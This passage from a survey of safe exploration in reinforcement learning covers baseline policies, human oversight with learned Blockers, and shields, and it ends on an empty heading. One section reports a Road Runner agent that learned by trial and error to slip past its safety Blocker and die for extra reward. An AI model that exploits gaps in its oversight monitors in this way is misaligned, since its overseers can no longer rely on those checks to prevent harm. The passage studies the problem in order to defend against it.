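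Such a penalty alone would keep the agent close to what it already knows. DOPE counteracts this with two kinds of optimism. It adds a bonus to the objective for rarely tried state-action pairs, and it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data.

Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the agent uses keeps its expected cost within the budget C. Up to constants and logarithms, the opening phase lasts S²AH⁴/(C − C_b)² episodes and the regret is at most SH³√(AK)/(C − C_b), where C_b is the baseline's cost, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, and K is the number of episodes. Halving the slack, C − C_b, makes the opening phase four times as long and doubles the regret bound.

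These numbers can be large even for small problems. In one experiment, a device with a 20-packet buffer streams media over a fast or a slow connection, and the budget limits its use of the fast one. The problem has 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode. With a budget of 5 and a baseline that uses 1 of it, the formula gives about 550,000 opening episodes, ignoring constant factors.

DOPE never exceeded the expected-cost limit in this task or in a smaller one with three states. OptCMDP, an algorithm without safe exploration, exceeded it substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier safe method, stuck to the baseline for so long that its regret was much higher than DOPE's. Less cautious baselines leave less slack but led to somewhat lower regret, probably because the agent loses less reward while it follows them. Bura and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial.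 That may be right for problems of this size, but the baseline still has to be safe, and the agent has to know its expected cost.

### Comparing each action with the baseline

DOPE chooses a policy for a whole episode and cannot replace an individual action once the episode has begun. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present an algorithm called SAILR that checks every action. The designer has to name the unsafe states, which the agent can never leave once it enters them. For each state s and action a, SAILR estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then follows the baseline μ. It then compares this with the risk of following the baseline straight away:

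A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ).

This difference is the action's advantage, but here a high value is bad. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the baseline's action replaces the agent's.

Suppose η is 0.05. If the baseline would fail with probability 0.01 from the current state and the agent's action raises this to 0.30, SAILR blocks the action. If the baseline would fail with probability 0.40 and the agent's action lowers this to 0.35, SAILR allows the action. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.20 would hand control to the baseline in the second case, even though the baseline is more likely to fail.

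Because the comparison is relative, the baseline only has to be safe from the states where episodes start. If Q is exact and η is zero, the agent with interventions is at least as safe as the baseline from the same starting states. This is because a run's extra risk is the discounted sum of the advantages of its actions, and SAILR permits no action with a positive advantage.

With a positive threshold η, small excesses can add up over a long run. The bound on the extra risk contains the term η/(1 − γ), and errors in Q are also divided by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 can add 0.1 to the probability of failure. A threshold of 0.01 raises the term to 1, so the bound then allows any probability of failure.

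SAILR also addresses the problem of the car that never learns to brake because something else always stops it. During training, an intervention counts as the end of the episode and brings a penalty of −1, so the agent learns to avoid situations where the baseline would step in. If the agent solves this modified task nearly perfectly, its policy is almost as safe as the baseline even after the interventions end.

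Blocking actions can also keep the agent from earning high rewards. Let P be the discounted probability that the best policy would take a blocked action at some point. The agent loses at most 2P/(1 − γ) in return, plus whatever it loses by solving the modified task imperfectly. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only if P is below one half.

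Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot, whose baseline simply slowed down, and on the half-cheetah, a running robot that had to keep one link within a range of heights. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than methods based on constrained optimisation, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah, and its final performance was competitive. One half-cheetah version, which used a simple prediction of the link's height after the next action, had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the interventions ended. Wagener and colleagues think this version sometimes left the agent in states where every action was blocked, so it could not learn to avoid interventions. Versions that predicted several steps ahead remained safe.

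### Exploring in a learned model

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) combine a safe baseline policy with planning in a learned model. They call the algorithm SOOPER, for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL. The baseline can come from recorded data or from training in an imperfect simulator.

SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the baseline. The predicted cost includes a penalty for uncertainty. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline chooses the action instead.

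Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has spent 2, and the model predicts a further cost of 2.5. With a penalty of 1 for uncertainty, the total is 5.5 and the baseline takes over. After more episodes, the model is more certain and the penalty falls to 0.2. The total is now 4.7, so the agent may try the action. (The example ignores discounting.)

The agent plans optimistically inside the model, where dangerous actions do no harm. It receives a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model's predictions are uncertain, even if the expected reward is low, because data from there may show that other policies are safe. A simulated run ends when the baseline would have to take over. At that point, SAILR gives the agent a fixed penalty, whereas SOOPER gives it a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would collect from there. The agent then chooses its own plan only if it expects more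 reward than it would get by handing over.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Wendl and colleagues also bound the total regret by a term of the order of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the agent's average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The guarantee requires several things:

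- The random disturbances are Gaussian.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants, and there is a known limit on how complex the dynamics are.
- The model is well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within its stated uncertainty with high probability.
- The baseline satisfies the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start. There is also a limit on its expected cost in every state, not only in those where episodes begin.

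The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks. Nothing guarantees this disagreement is well calibrated, so the experiments provide separate evidence rather than simply confirming the theorem.

Wendl and colleagues trained baselines under altered dynamics for five simulated tasks, then let the agent learn under the true dynamics. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and estimated the expected cost from 128 runs at a time. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. The comparison included SAILR, and on each task SOOPER matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget in a version of the cart-pole task where the agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, and in a navigation task with a baseline learned from 2 million recorded steps.

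Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller issued 60 commands a second, and both the motors and the position measurements had delays. The baseline came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's reward rose to roughly twice the baseline's, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. This is stronger evidence than another simulation, since nobody designed the delays to suit the method. However, the test covered only one car on one small course, and the budget limits an average cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre. They leave two harder problems for future work: limiting the probability of entering particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

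### What a weak baseline still limits

With SOOPER, the race car doubled its baseline's reward, and in theory the agent approaches the best safe policy however little reward the baseline earns. This largely answers the common objection that a weak baseline limits what the agent can learn, when "weak" means earning little reward. García and Fernández raise that objection to methods that learn only from demonstrations, whose performance depends heavily on the teacher.

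A baseline can also be weak at recovering from danger. SOOPER does not solve that problem because, like SAILR, it evaluates an action by what would happen if the baseline took over afterwards. Suppose the car's baseline never brakes harder than 2 m/s², although the brakes can manage 8. From 20 m/s, this baseline needs 100 metres to stop. If the budget leaves almost no room for crashes, the agent cannot drive at 20 m/s within 100 metres of the wall, even though the car could stop in 25. The agent can still park if it approaches slowly, because the baseline needs only 6.25 metres to stop from 5 m/s.

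More data does not remove this limit. The penalty for uncertainty disappears as the model improves, but even an exact model predicts that the baseline would crash from 50 metres. SOOPER's theorem excludes such cases by requiring a bound on the baseline's cost in every state. In practice, designers would have to check that their baseline recovers well in states it would rarely reach on its own, and the same gap in coverage affects PI-SRL.

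A better baseline would let the agent explore more, and the agent can help produce one. Wagener and colleagues show that, among the intervention rules that achieve the lowest possible risk, the one built on the safest possible policy leaves the agent the most freedom. They suggest using new data to improve the rule during training. The car could test its brakes at full strength 150 metres from the wall, where gentle braking would still stop it if the test failed. A new baseline that brakes at 8 m/s² would then let the agent drive at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall.

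## How does human intervention keep exploration safe, and what does it cost?

A baseline policy has to be built in advance and cope with every state that exploration leads to. A person watching the agent can instead deal with dangers as they come up, as a driving instructor does with a learner. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) turned this practice into a training scheme called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and estimated how much human time it needs.

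At every time step, a human overseer sees the state and the action the agent proposes. The overseer lets acceptable actions through. If an action is catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Nobody has to write down a definition of danger, because the overseer's decisions set the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

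Each decision also produces a labelled example, which records the state, the action and whether the person blocked it. These examples train a Blocker, a classifier that imitates the person. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, the person stops watching and the Blocker takes over permanently. It sits between the agent and the environment, so it works with any learning algorithm.

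A dangerous action that the Blocker misses causes a violation, while a false alarm only restricts the agent. The method therefore starts with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and gradually raises it until the agent can learn the task. When the Blocker stops an action, it either substitutes one that the person chose in advance or makes the agent choose again.

### Three Atari games

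Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. Researchers normally let agents die millions of times in these games, so the team declared certain outcomes to be violations. Two team members oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | What counts as a violation | Result with human and Blocker |
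|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No violations |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No violations |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

The agents committed more than ten thousand violations in each game without human oversight. Oversight did not stop them from learning to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 deaths per frame, which is still about a hundred deaths per million frames.

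The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including some with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempted violation, and the agents could still master the game. This is encouraging, although the Blocker only had to learn a rule about a single strip of the screen.

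### Why a penalty alone was not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a permanent Blocker is necessary when agents can learn from penalties. A human blocked a second set of agents' dangerous actions at first, but after that the agents received only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so a violation was never worth it. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to between −1 and +1, which made the penalty weaker. Agents trained this way committed far fewer violations than agents without any oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

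One possible reason is that the agents chose their actions partly at random, so they would occasionally pick a bad one. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. An agent that reliably avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, and further training can then overwrite what the penalties taught it.

To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had trained on Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a violation. With normal settings, it made 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one every 83 episodes. When they removed the randomness, so that the agent always chose the action it rated highest, the rate rose to 0.079. When they switched off learning but kept the randomness, the rate dropped to 0.003, and with both switched off it was zero. The agent's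 probability of choosing a catastrophic action also kept changing after it had mastered the game, ranging between one in a billion and 0.3.

This is good evidence for forgetting, at least in Pong. It also qualifies the penalty calculation by Thomas and colleagues, because an agent can learn a policy that avoids crashes and later forget it. The Blocker prevents the resulting violations because it does not change while the agent learns.

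### How the agent got past the first Blocker

A fixed Blocker showed a weakness in Road Runner, a game where the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Learning agents often discover that if they die at the right moment on Level 1, they repeat part of the level and earn more than they would on Level 2. They are therefore rewarded for the deaths that the Blocker has to prevent.

The first version of the Blocker worked well for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because this position looks different from the others in the game. The agent found this gap by trial and error, without needing to understand the Blocker. It tried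 many actions at random, and when some led to a death that increased its total reward, it became more likely to repeat them.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 that had trained the Blocker. After they retrained it, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so errors in the human labels had caused many of the deaths. A test on held-back examples had not revealed the problem because those examples came from an agent that had not yet learned the trick.

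### The price of the labels

Most of the human cost is the time it takes to collect enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted violation, and N is the number of attempted violations the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

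The overseer needed this little time because a new agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone, so 120 attempts soon occur. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If training had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach one simple rule about the bottom of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 11 months.

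Dangers that appear late in a task also take up a lot of human time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years, and even at 0.1 seconds, which they treat as the limit of human speed, it would take nearly four months.

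They suggest several ways to reduce the human work required. The person could take a break whenever the agent is far from danger or in a region the Blocker already handles well. But then something has to decide when to call the person back, and it must never miss a new kind of danger. An agent could also seek out dangerous actions early, which would lower ρ.

Lowering ρ saves time but makes each minute of watching more demanding. Suppose the overseer has to catch 120 attempted violations and has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance of catching them all is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. For a 95% chance, the overseer could miss only about one in 2,300. Collecting the data safely therefore requires a very reliable overseer, even before accounting for the Blocker's errors.

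### What the overseer has to manage

The scheme assumes that a person can recognise danger in time. If an instructor with a second brake pedal needs 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and react, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 16 metres in that time and then needs 25 metres to stop. The instructor must therefore notice the danger at least 41 metres from the wall, although the car could still stop from 25. The 0.8 seconds is the time needed to judge a frame of a slowed-down game of Pong, so it is only a stand-in for a reaction time in traffic. A slower instructor has to intervene earlier and will therefore block more harmless actions.

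A computer game can be slowed down so that a person can oversee it, but a moving car cannot. Saunders and colleagues say human oversight therefore won't work for inherently fast tasks, and that slowing down other tasks may make learning too slow. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) faced the same limit in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a robot to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They judged live corrections impractical for this task, so they recorded 30 expert demonstrations beforehand.

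The person also has to stay alert. Saunders and colleagues timed their overseers but did not report how many dangers the overseers missed, or whether they became less accurate over four and a half hours. The only evidence is indirect. In Road Runner, two researchers who had designed the experiment made enough labelling errors to affect the result, even though the game was slowed down and the rule was clear. People with less interest in the outcome might well do worse over a longer period.

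Another assumption is that a correction at the last moment is enough. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still escape it just before it happens. In Pong, for example, the agent can stay out of the forbidden zone by moving the paddle up. Losing a point may not be locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. All the violations in their experiments were locally avoidable, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. The crash of the car heading for the wall is not locally avoidable, because it becomes inevitable well before it happens.

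Finally, the Blocker has to keep working as the agent changes, as it did in Pong but at first not in Road Runner.

### Looking further ahead

Two later projects also aimed to prevent violations, but gave the agent a learned model of its environment. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used the model mainly to reduce human labour. Their agent first plans with the model, and its successful runs then give a second learner, which works by trial and error, a good start. A person oversees up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker takes over. They counted violations in two small grid worlds, one with fire squares and one with an island surrounded by water.

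| Agent | Fire grid, no Blocker | Fire grid, with Blocker | Island, no Blocker | Island, with Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error only | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Starts by planning with a learned model | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

The Blocker helped both agents but helped the planning agent much more, perhaps partly because planning gave the Blocker better training data. On the island, after 1,000 steps of human oversight, the planning agent's Blocker classified 89% of a test set correctly, compared with 78% for the other agent's.

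The Blocker caught every dangerous action in the test set, yet the agent still entered the water 22 times during training. The agent probably later reached situations the test set did not cover, as in Road Runner, though the test set may also have been too small to reveal rare errors. Prakash and colleagues deliberately used a Blocker that still made some errors so that differences between agents would be easier to see. With 2,000 steps of human data, the Blocker made no errors on the test set.

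*Look Before You Leap* deals with the last-moment problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) call their method MBHI, short for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Intervention. Before the agent acts, MBHI uses a learned model to predict what will happen over the next several steps if the agent follows its current policy. A group of Blockers, trained on human labels, estimates the probability of a violation at each predicted step. If the highest of these estimates exceeds a threshold, a planner searches the model for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one. The person labels only actual contact with an obstacle, and the model works out how early the agent has to turn away. (People can also judge imagined runs themselves, as in the work of Rahtz and colleagues.)

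The clearest test used a puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck could brake from full speed in a single step. In the other, its top speed was 0.025 and its greatest deceleration was 0.002 per step, so it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that used the same Blocker and replaced actions in the same way but did not look ahead. HIRL protected the puck that could stop in one step but failed with the slow-braking puck and on three harder tasks involving a robot arm and a four-legged robot. MBHI reduced violations on all of these tasks, but Xu and colleagues describe violations as almost zero only for the puck.

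The method depends on predicting enough steps ahead. Predicting five steps would not protect a puck that needs 13 to stop, so the designer has to know roughly how long an escape takes. Once the prediction was long enough, extending it further barely changed the number of violations. The learned model also has to predict braking accurately, just as a simulator does.

A person spent about three hours on labels for the puck and the arm and about five for the four-legged robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. Xu and colleagues kept this time short by hiding the penalties from the agent during the oversight phase and sometimes starting it next to the obstacle, so that it encountered danger more often. Starting next to the obstacle is a practical way to lower ρ in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean deliberately placing the robot next to the hazard.

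### Interventions as lessons

In most of the more recent work, people intervene mainly to help the agent learn faster. They still stop the robot from doing damage, but the researchers report success rates and training times and usually do not count violations during training.

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows the car that something went wrong, but emergency braking is a poor example to copy. The agent's only reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, so it learns to act in ways that don't require anyone to intervene. SAILR, described earlier, also penalised interventions, but it kept the task's own reward and used a calculated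 estimate of risk to decide when to intervene.

The method tolerates a person who acts badly as long as they judge well. Suppose the person usually intervenes when the agent's action is worse than their own by more than δ, according to some reference policy they have in mind. The theory then limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The shortfall is at most

min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the person's own policy) + δε/(1 − γ),

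where ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. For a comparable method that copies the person's corrections, the bound contains only the shortfall of the person's own policy, plus a similar error term. An instructor who can recognise good parking but parks badly is therefore more useful to RLIF than to an imitator.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts, scoring agents on a scale where 100 is the level of a good reference policy. On a two-legged walking task, an expert that scored about 20 helped RLIF reach 103, while HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 12. When the expert intervened at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 19, so RLIF was learning mostly from the timing of the interventions. With a real person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in every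 test after 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

The dependence on timing also affects safety, because if the person regularly overlooks some danger, the agent gets no penalty for it and has no incentive to avoid it. Luo and colleagues say that human oversight may make training safer in practice, but they leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

HIL-SERL, the system that includes the Jenga task, uses the operator's corrections as training data. The operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot learn and takes over with a three-dimensional mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from. A classifier detects from camera images when the task is complete and gives a reward. The robot learned to install computer memory, assemble a shelf and fit parts of a car dashboard. Training took one to two and a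 half hours for most tasks and six hours for threading a timing belt. The robot succeeded in every test on these tasks. A policy trained only to imitate people, on a similar amount of human data, succeeded in 29% of tests at installing the memory and 2% at threading the belt.

Much of the protection against damage in HIL-SERL comes from the low-level controller, which turns the agent's commands into movements and limits those commands in tasks that involve contact. Luo and colleagues say the controller has to be safe enough for the agent to try random actions. They also advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task can make the agent overestimate how well it is doing, which destabilises learning. This advice can conflict with safety, since an operator who cared only about preventing damage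 would take over whenever in doubt.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used little data and no task reward to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. When a person takes over, the algorithm assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced. It then spreads these values to earlier steps, so the agent also learns to avoid situations that lead to interventions. Training also pulls the agent's policy towards the person's actions.

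The robots chose a new action every 0.2 seconds. Training took 2,000 steps and finished within 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. The delivery robot then drove along a corridor on its own, using only colour and depth images. It passed 85% of fixed obstacles and 90% of moving people, and made every emergency stop. A robot trained only to imitate a person passed 50% of fixed obstacles and 45% of moving people, and made 60% of emergency stops.

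These results are impressive for seven minutes of supervision, but the tests took place after training, so they do not show whether the robot hit anything while it was learning. Each kind of test had 20 trials, so the 90% success rate means that the robot failed to pass a moving person twice. Peng and colleagues ran a driving simulation with an automated expert in place of a person, and the expert itself crashed in about 10% of episodes, so an overseer like that can speed up learning but cannot keep violations at zero.

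### Letting another agent decide when to step in

A method that learns quickly can still need a lot of human intervention. When Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on five tasks of their own, the operator controlled the robot for 54% of the training steps. Their method, *UniIntervene++*, gives most of this work to a second learning agent, which repeatedly chooses what controls the robot next. It can leave the policy in charge, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program that combines basic movements for the task. Each call for help carries a penalty, so the second agent learns to ask only when it is worthwhile. A person can still override everything.

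Constant help could hide how good the policy has become, so the system sets aside periods when the policy has to work alone, and measures the policy's progress along the demonstrated path. These periods get longer after several successes and shorter if the robot strays too far or someone has to stop it for safety.

The five tasks included inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. UniIntervene++ succeeded in an average of 89.67% of the final tests, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, and the person controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. On a task of moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a similar arm from 20 demonstrations and human corrections, also measures success without help, the amount of human intervention and how efficiently the robot works.

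During UniIntervene++'s training, the robot received automated help on 56% of steps. Much of the knowledge came from the program for the task, and when Lin and colleagues removed that program, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they checked. Some of the human effort has probably moved from steering the robot to preparing this program, which takes less effort if the program works for many training runs.

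The 0.77% figure also covers only the steps on which a person had control, not the time they spent watching. Someone must still be ready to take over when the robot gets into danger. According to Lin and colleagues, this happened mostly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, so a person might watch for about two hours and rarely touch the controls. Lin and colleagues did not test whether someone in that position still reacts in time.

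## How does verified exploration check each action against a hand-written model?

In verified exploration, a designer writes down once how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves, and a program checks each action against that model, so a person does not have to judge every action. The car and the wall were a small example, in which knowing the braking rate lets anyone work out whether the car can still stop. Verified exploration does the same for more complicated models, and its check covers every future that the model allows.

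The hand-written model can be much simpler than the environment. It has to describe the danger and how the agent and other objects move, but it can leave out the rewards and everything else that doesn't affect safety.

### Shields for finite models

A shield is a component, computed from a model, that removes or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer supplies a precise statement of what must never happen and a coarse model with finitely many states. The model must include everything the environment might do next, but it doesn't need probabilities.

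The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent has to save energy and learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The shield comes from solving a game in which the environment picks the worst flows the model allows. The usual method starts with the set of states that already break the rules. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the system into that set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no more states can be added. The states left out are recoverable. An action passes the check if every state it could lead to is recoverable.

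For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the agent can also submit a ranked list of them, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Rejected actions get either a penalty or the same reward as the substitute. Either way, the learned policy can still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training, as does the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues.

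Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rules as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank. The shielded agents broke no safety rules, and in most of the tasks they learned faster. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shield did not affect the score in *Seaquest*. The researchers call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the state.

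### A cliff with a slippery edge

In the tank, the agent can always rule out a violation completely. Where chance can cause one at almost any time, a shield that tolerates no risk may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate how risky each action is. The risk of an action is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it:

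risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) is the smallest risk(s, a) of any action available in s.

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V is 1 in every unsafe state. A program called a model checker can compute V by starting with V at 0 in all other states and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

The simplest rule permits an action if its risk does not exceed a fixed threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses this rule. In a small example grid, one row of cells runs along a cliff and a second row lies further inland. The agent has to move at every time step. When it moves along the edge, it slips over the cliff with probability 0.1, and every other move goes as intended. One edge cell has a wall on its inland side, so from there the agent can reach another cell only by moving along the edge again.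 The threshold is 0.15.

| Action | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Step inland from an open edge cell | 0 | Permitted |
| Step along the edge to another open cell | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | Permitted |
| Step along the edge into the walled cell | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | Blocked |
| Step along the edge out of the walled cell, to an open one | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | Permitted |
| Step off the cliff | 1 | Blocked |

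The shield blocks the step into the walled cell because the agent would need a second slippery step to get out. The first step is no more slippery than the others.

With a threshold of 0.05, an agent that started in the walled cell would have no permitted action. In such cases, Pranger and Könighofer allow the least risky actions. Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem with a relative threshold. They permit an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. Because δ lies between 0 and 1, the safest action is always permitted. But on the open part of the edge the lowest available risk is zero, so any δ above zero blocks every step along the edge, however small the chance of slipping.

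Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts move from observations in small mazes. Because the dots don't matter for safety, the researchers left them out of the model, which cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even so, they could calculate risks only over the next ten steps, and doing so for the largest maze took five and a half hours.

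Over 300 training episodes, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent never won, with or without a shield. The check has to look far enough ahead, as with the slow-braking puck of Xu and colleagues, and ten steps were not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

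Some later shields calculate risks while the agent is running, and only for states it could reach soon. This saves storage and avoids long preparation. However, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that nothing limits how long each calculation takes, so the approach suits tasks where the agent can safely stop and wait. It does not suit a car 27 metres from a wall, which cannot safely wait for a calculation to finish.

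### How permitted risks add up

On the open part of the edge, the shield permits every step because each has a risk of only 0.1. An agent that takes three such steps falls with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, and one that takes ten falls with probability 65%. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the agent then behaves as safely as possible, which here means going inland, but nothing makes it do so.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a similar three-step example and conclude that standard probabilistic shields do not limit the total risk. With a threshold of 0.15, the agent may therefore fall in more than 15% of runs. The problem disappears if the threshold is zero.

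One remedy is to keep a running total of the probability of falling. The first step along the edge adds 0.1. The agent reaches the second step with probability 0.9, so that step adds 0.09, for a total of 0.19. If the limit for the whole run is 0.15, the shield has to block the second step. This works on the cliff because the agent either falls or continues along a single path.

A shield that checks each action separately fails to enforce a limit on a policy's overall risk if chance can lead the agent to different places. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, and the probability of death must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room has a risk of exactly 0.5, which is acceptable, but under a policy that takes it in both rooms, the agent always dies. When the agent reaches for the fatal door in the left room,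 the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the door may interfere with an acceptable policy, but permitting the fatal door in both rooms, on different runs, allows the policy under which the agent always dies.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. They describe several compromises:

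- An optimistic shield keeps the running total and assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but in the two rooms it permits both fatal doors.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It guarantees the limit, but permits neither fatal door. In the experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows only the safest ones.
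- A third kind commits in advance to the choices it will permit, such as the fatal door on the left only. It guarantees the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee.

Heck and colleagues build shields that approach the third kind. Their method goes through past runs and permits each choice the agent made if the total risk stays within the limit. The shield can also permit more choices between episodes while the agent learns. In their experiments, these shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones, but they sometimes needed many recorded choices. The order of the choices also matters, because a useless risky choice that the shield permits early can use up the risk allowance for a useful one.

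### A proof for continuous motion

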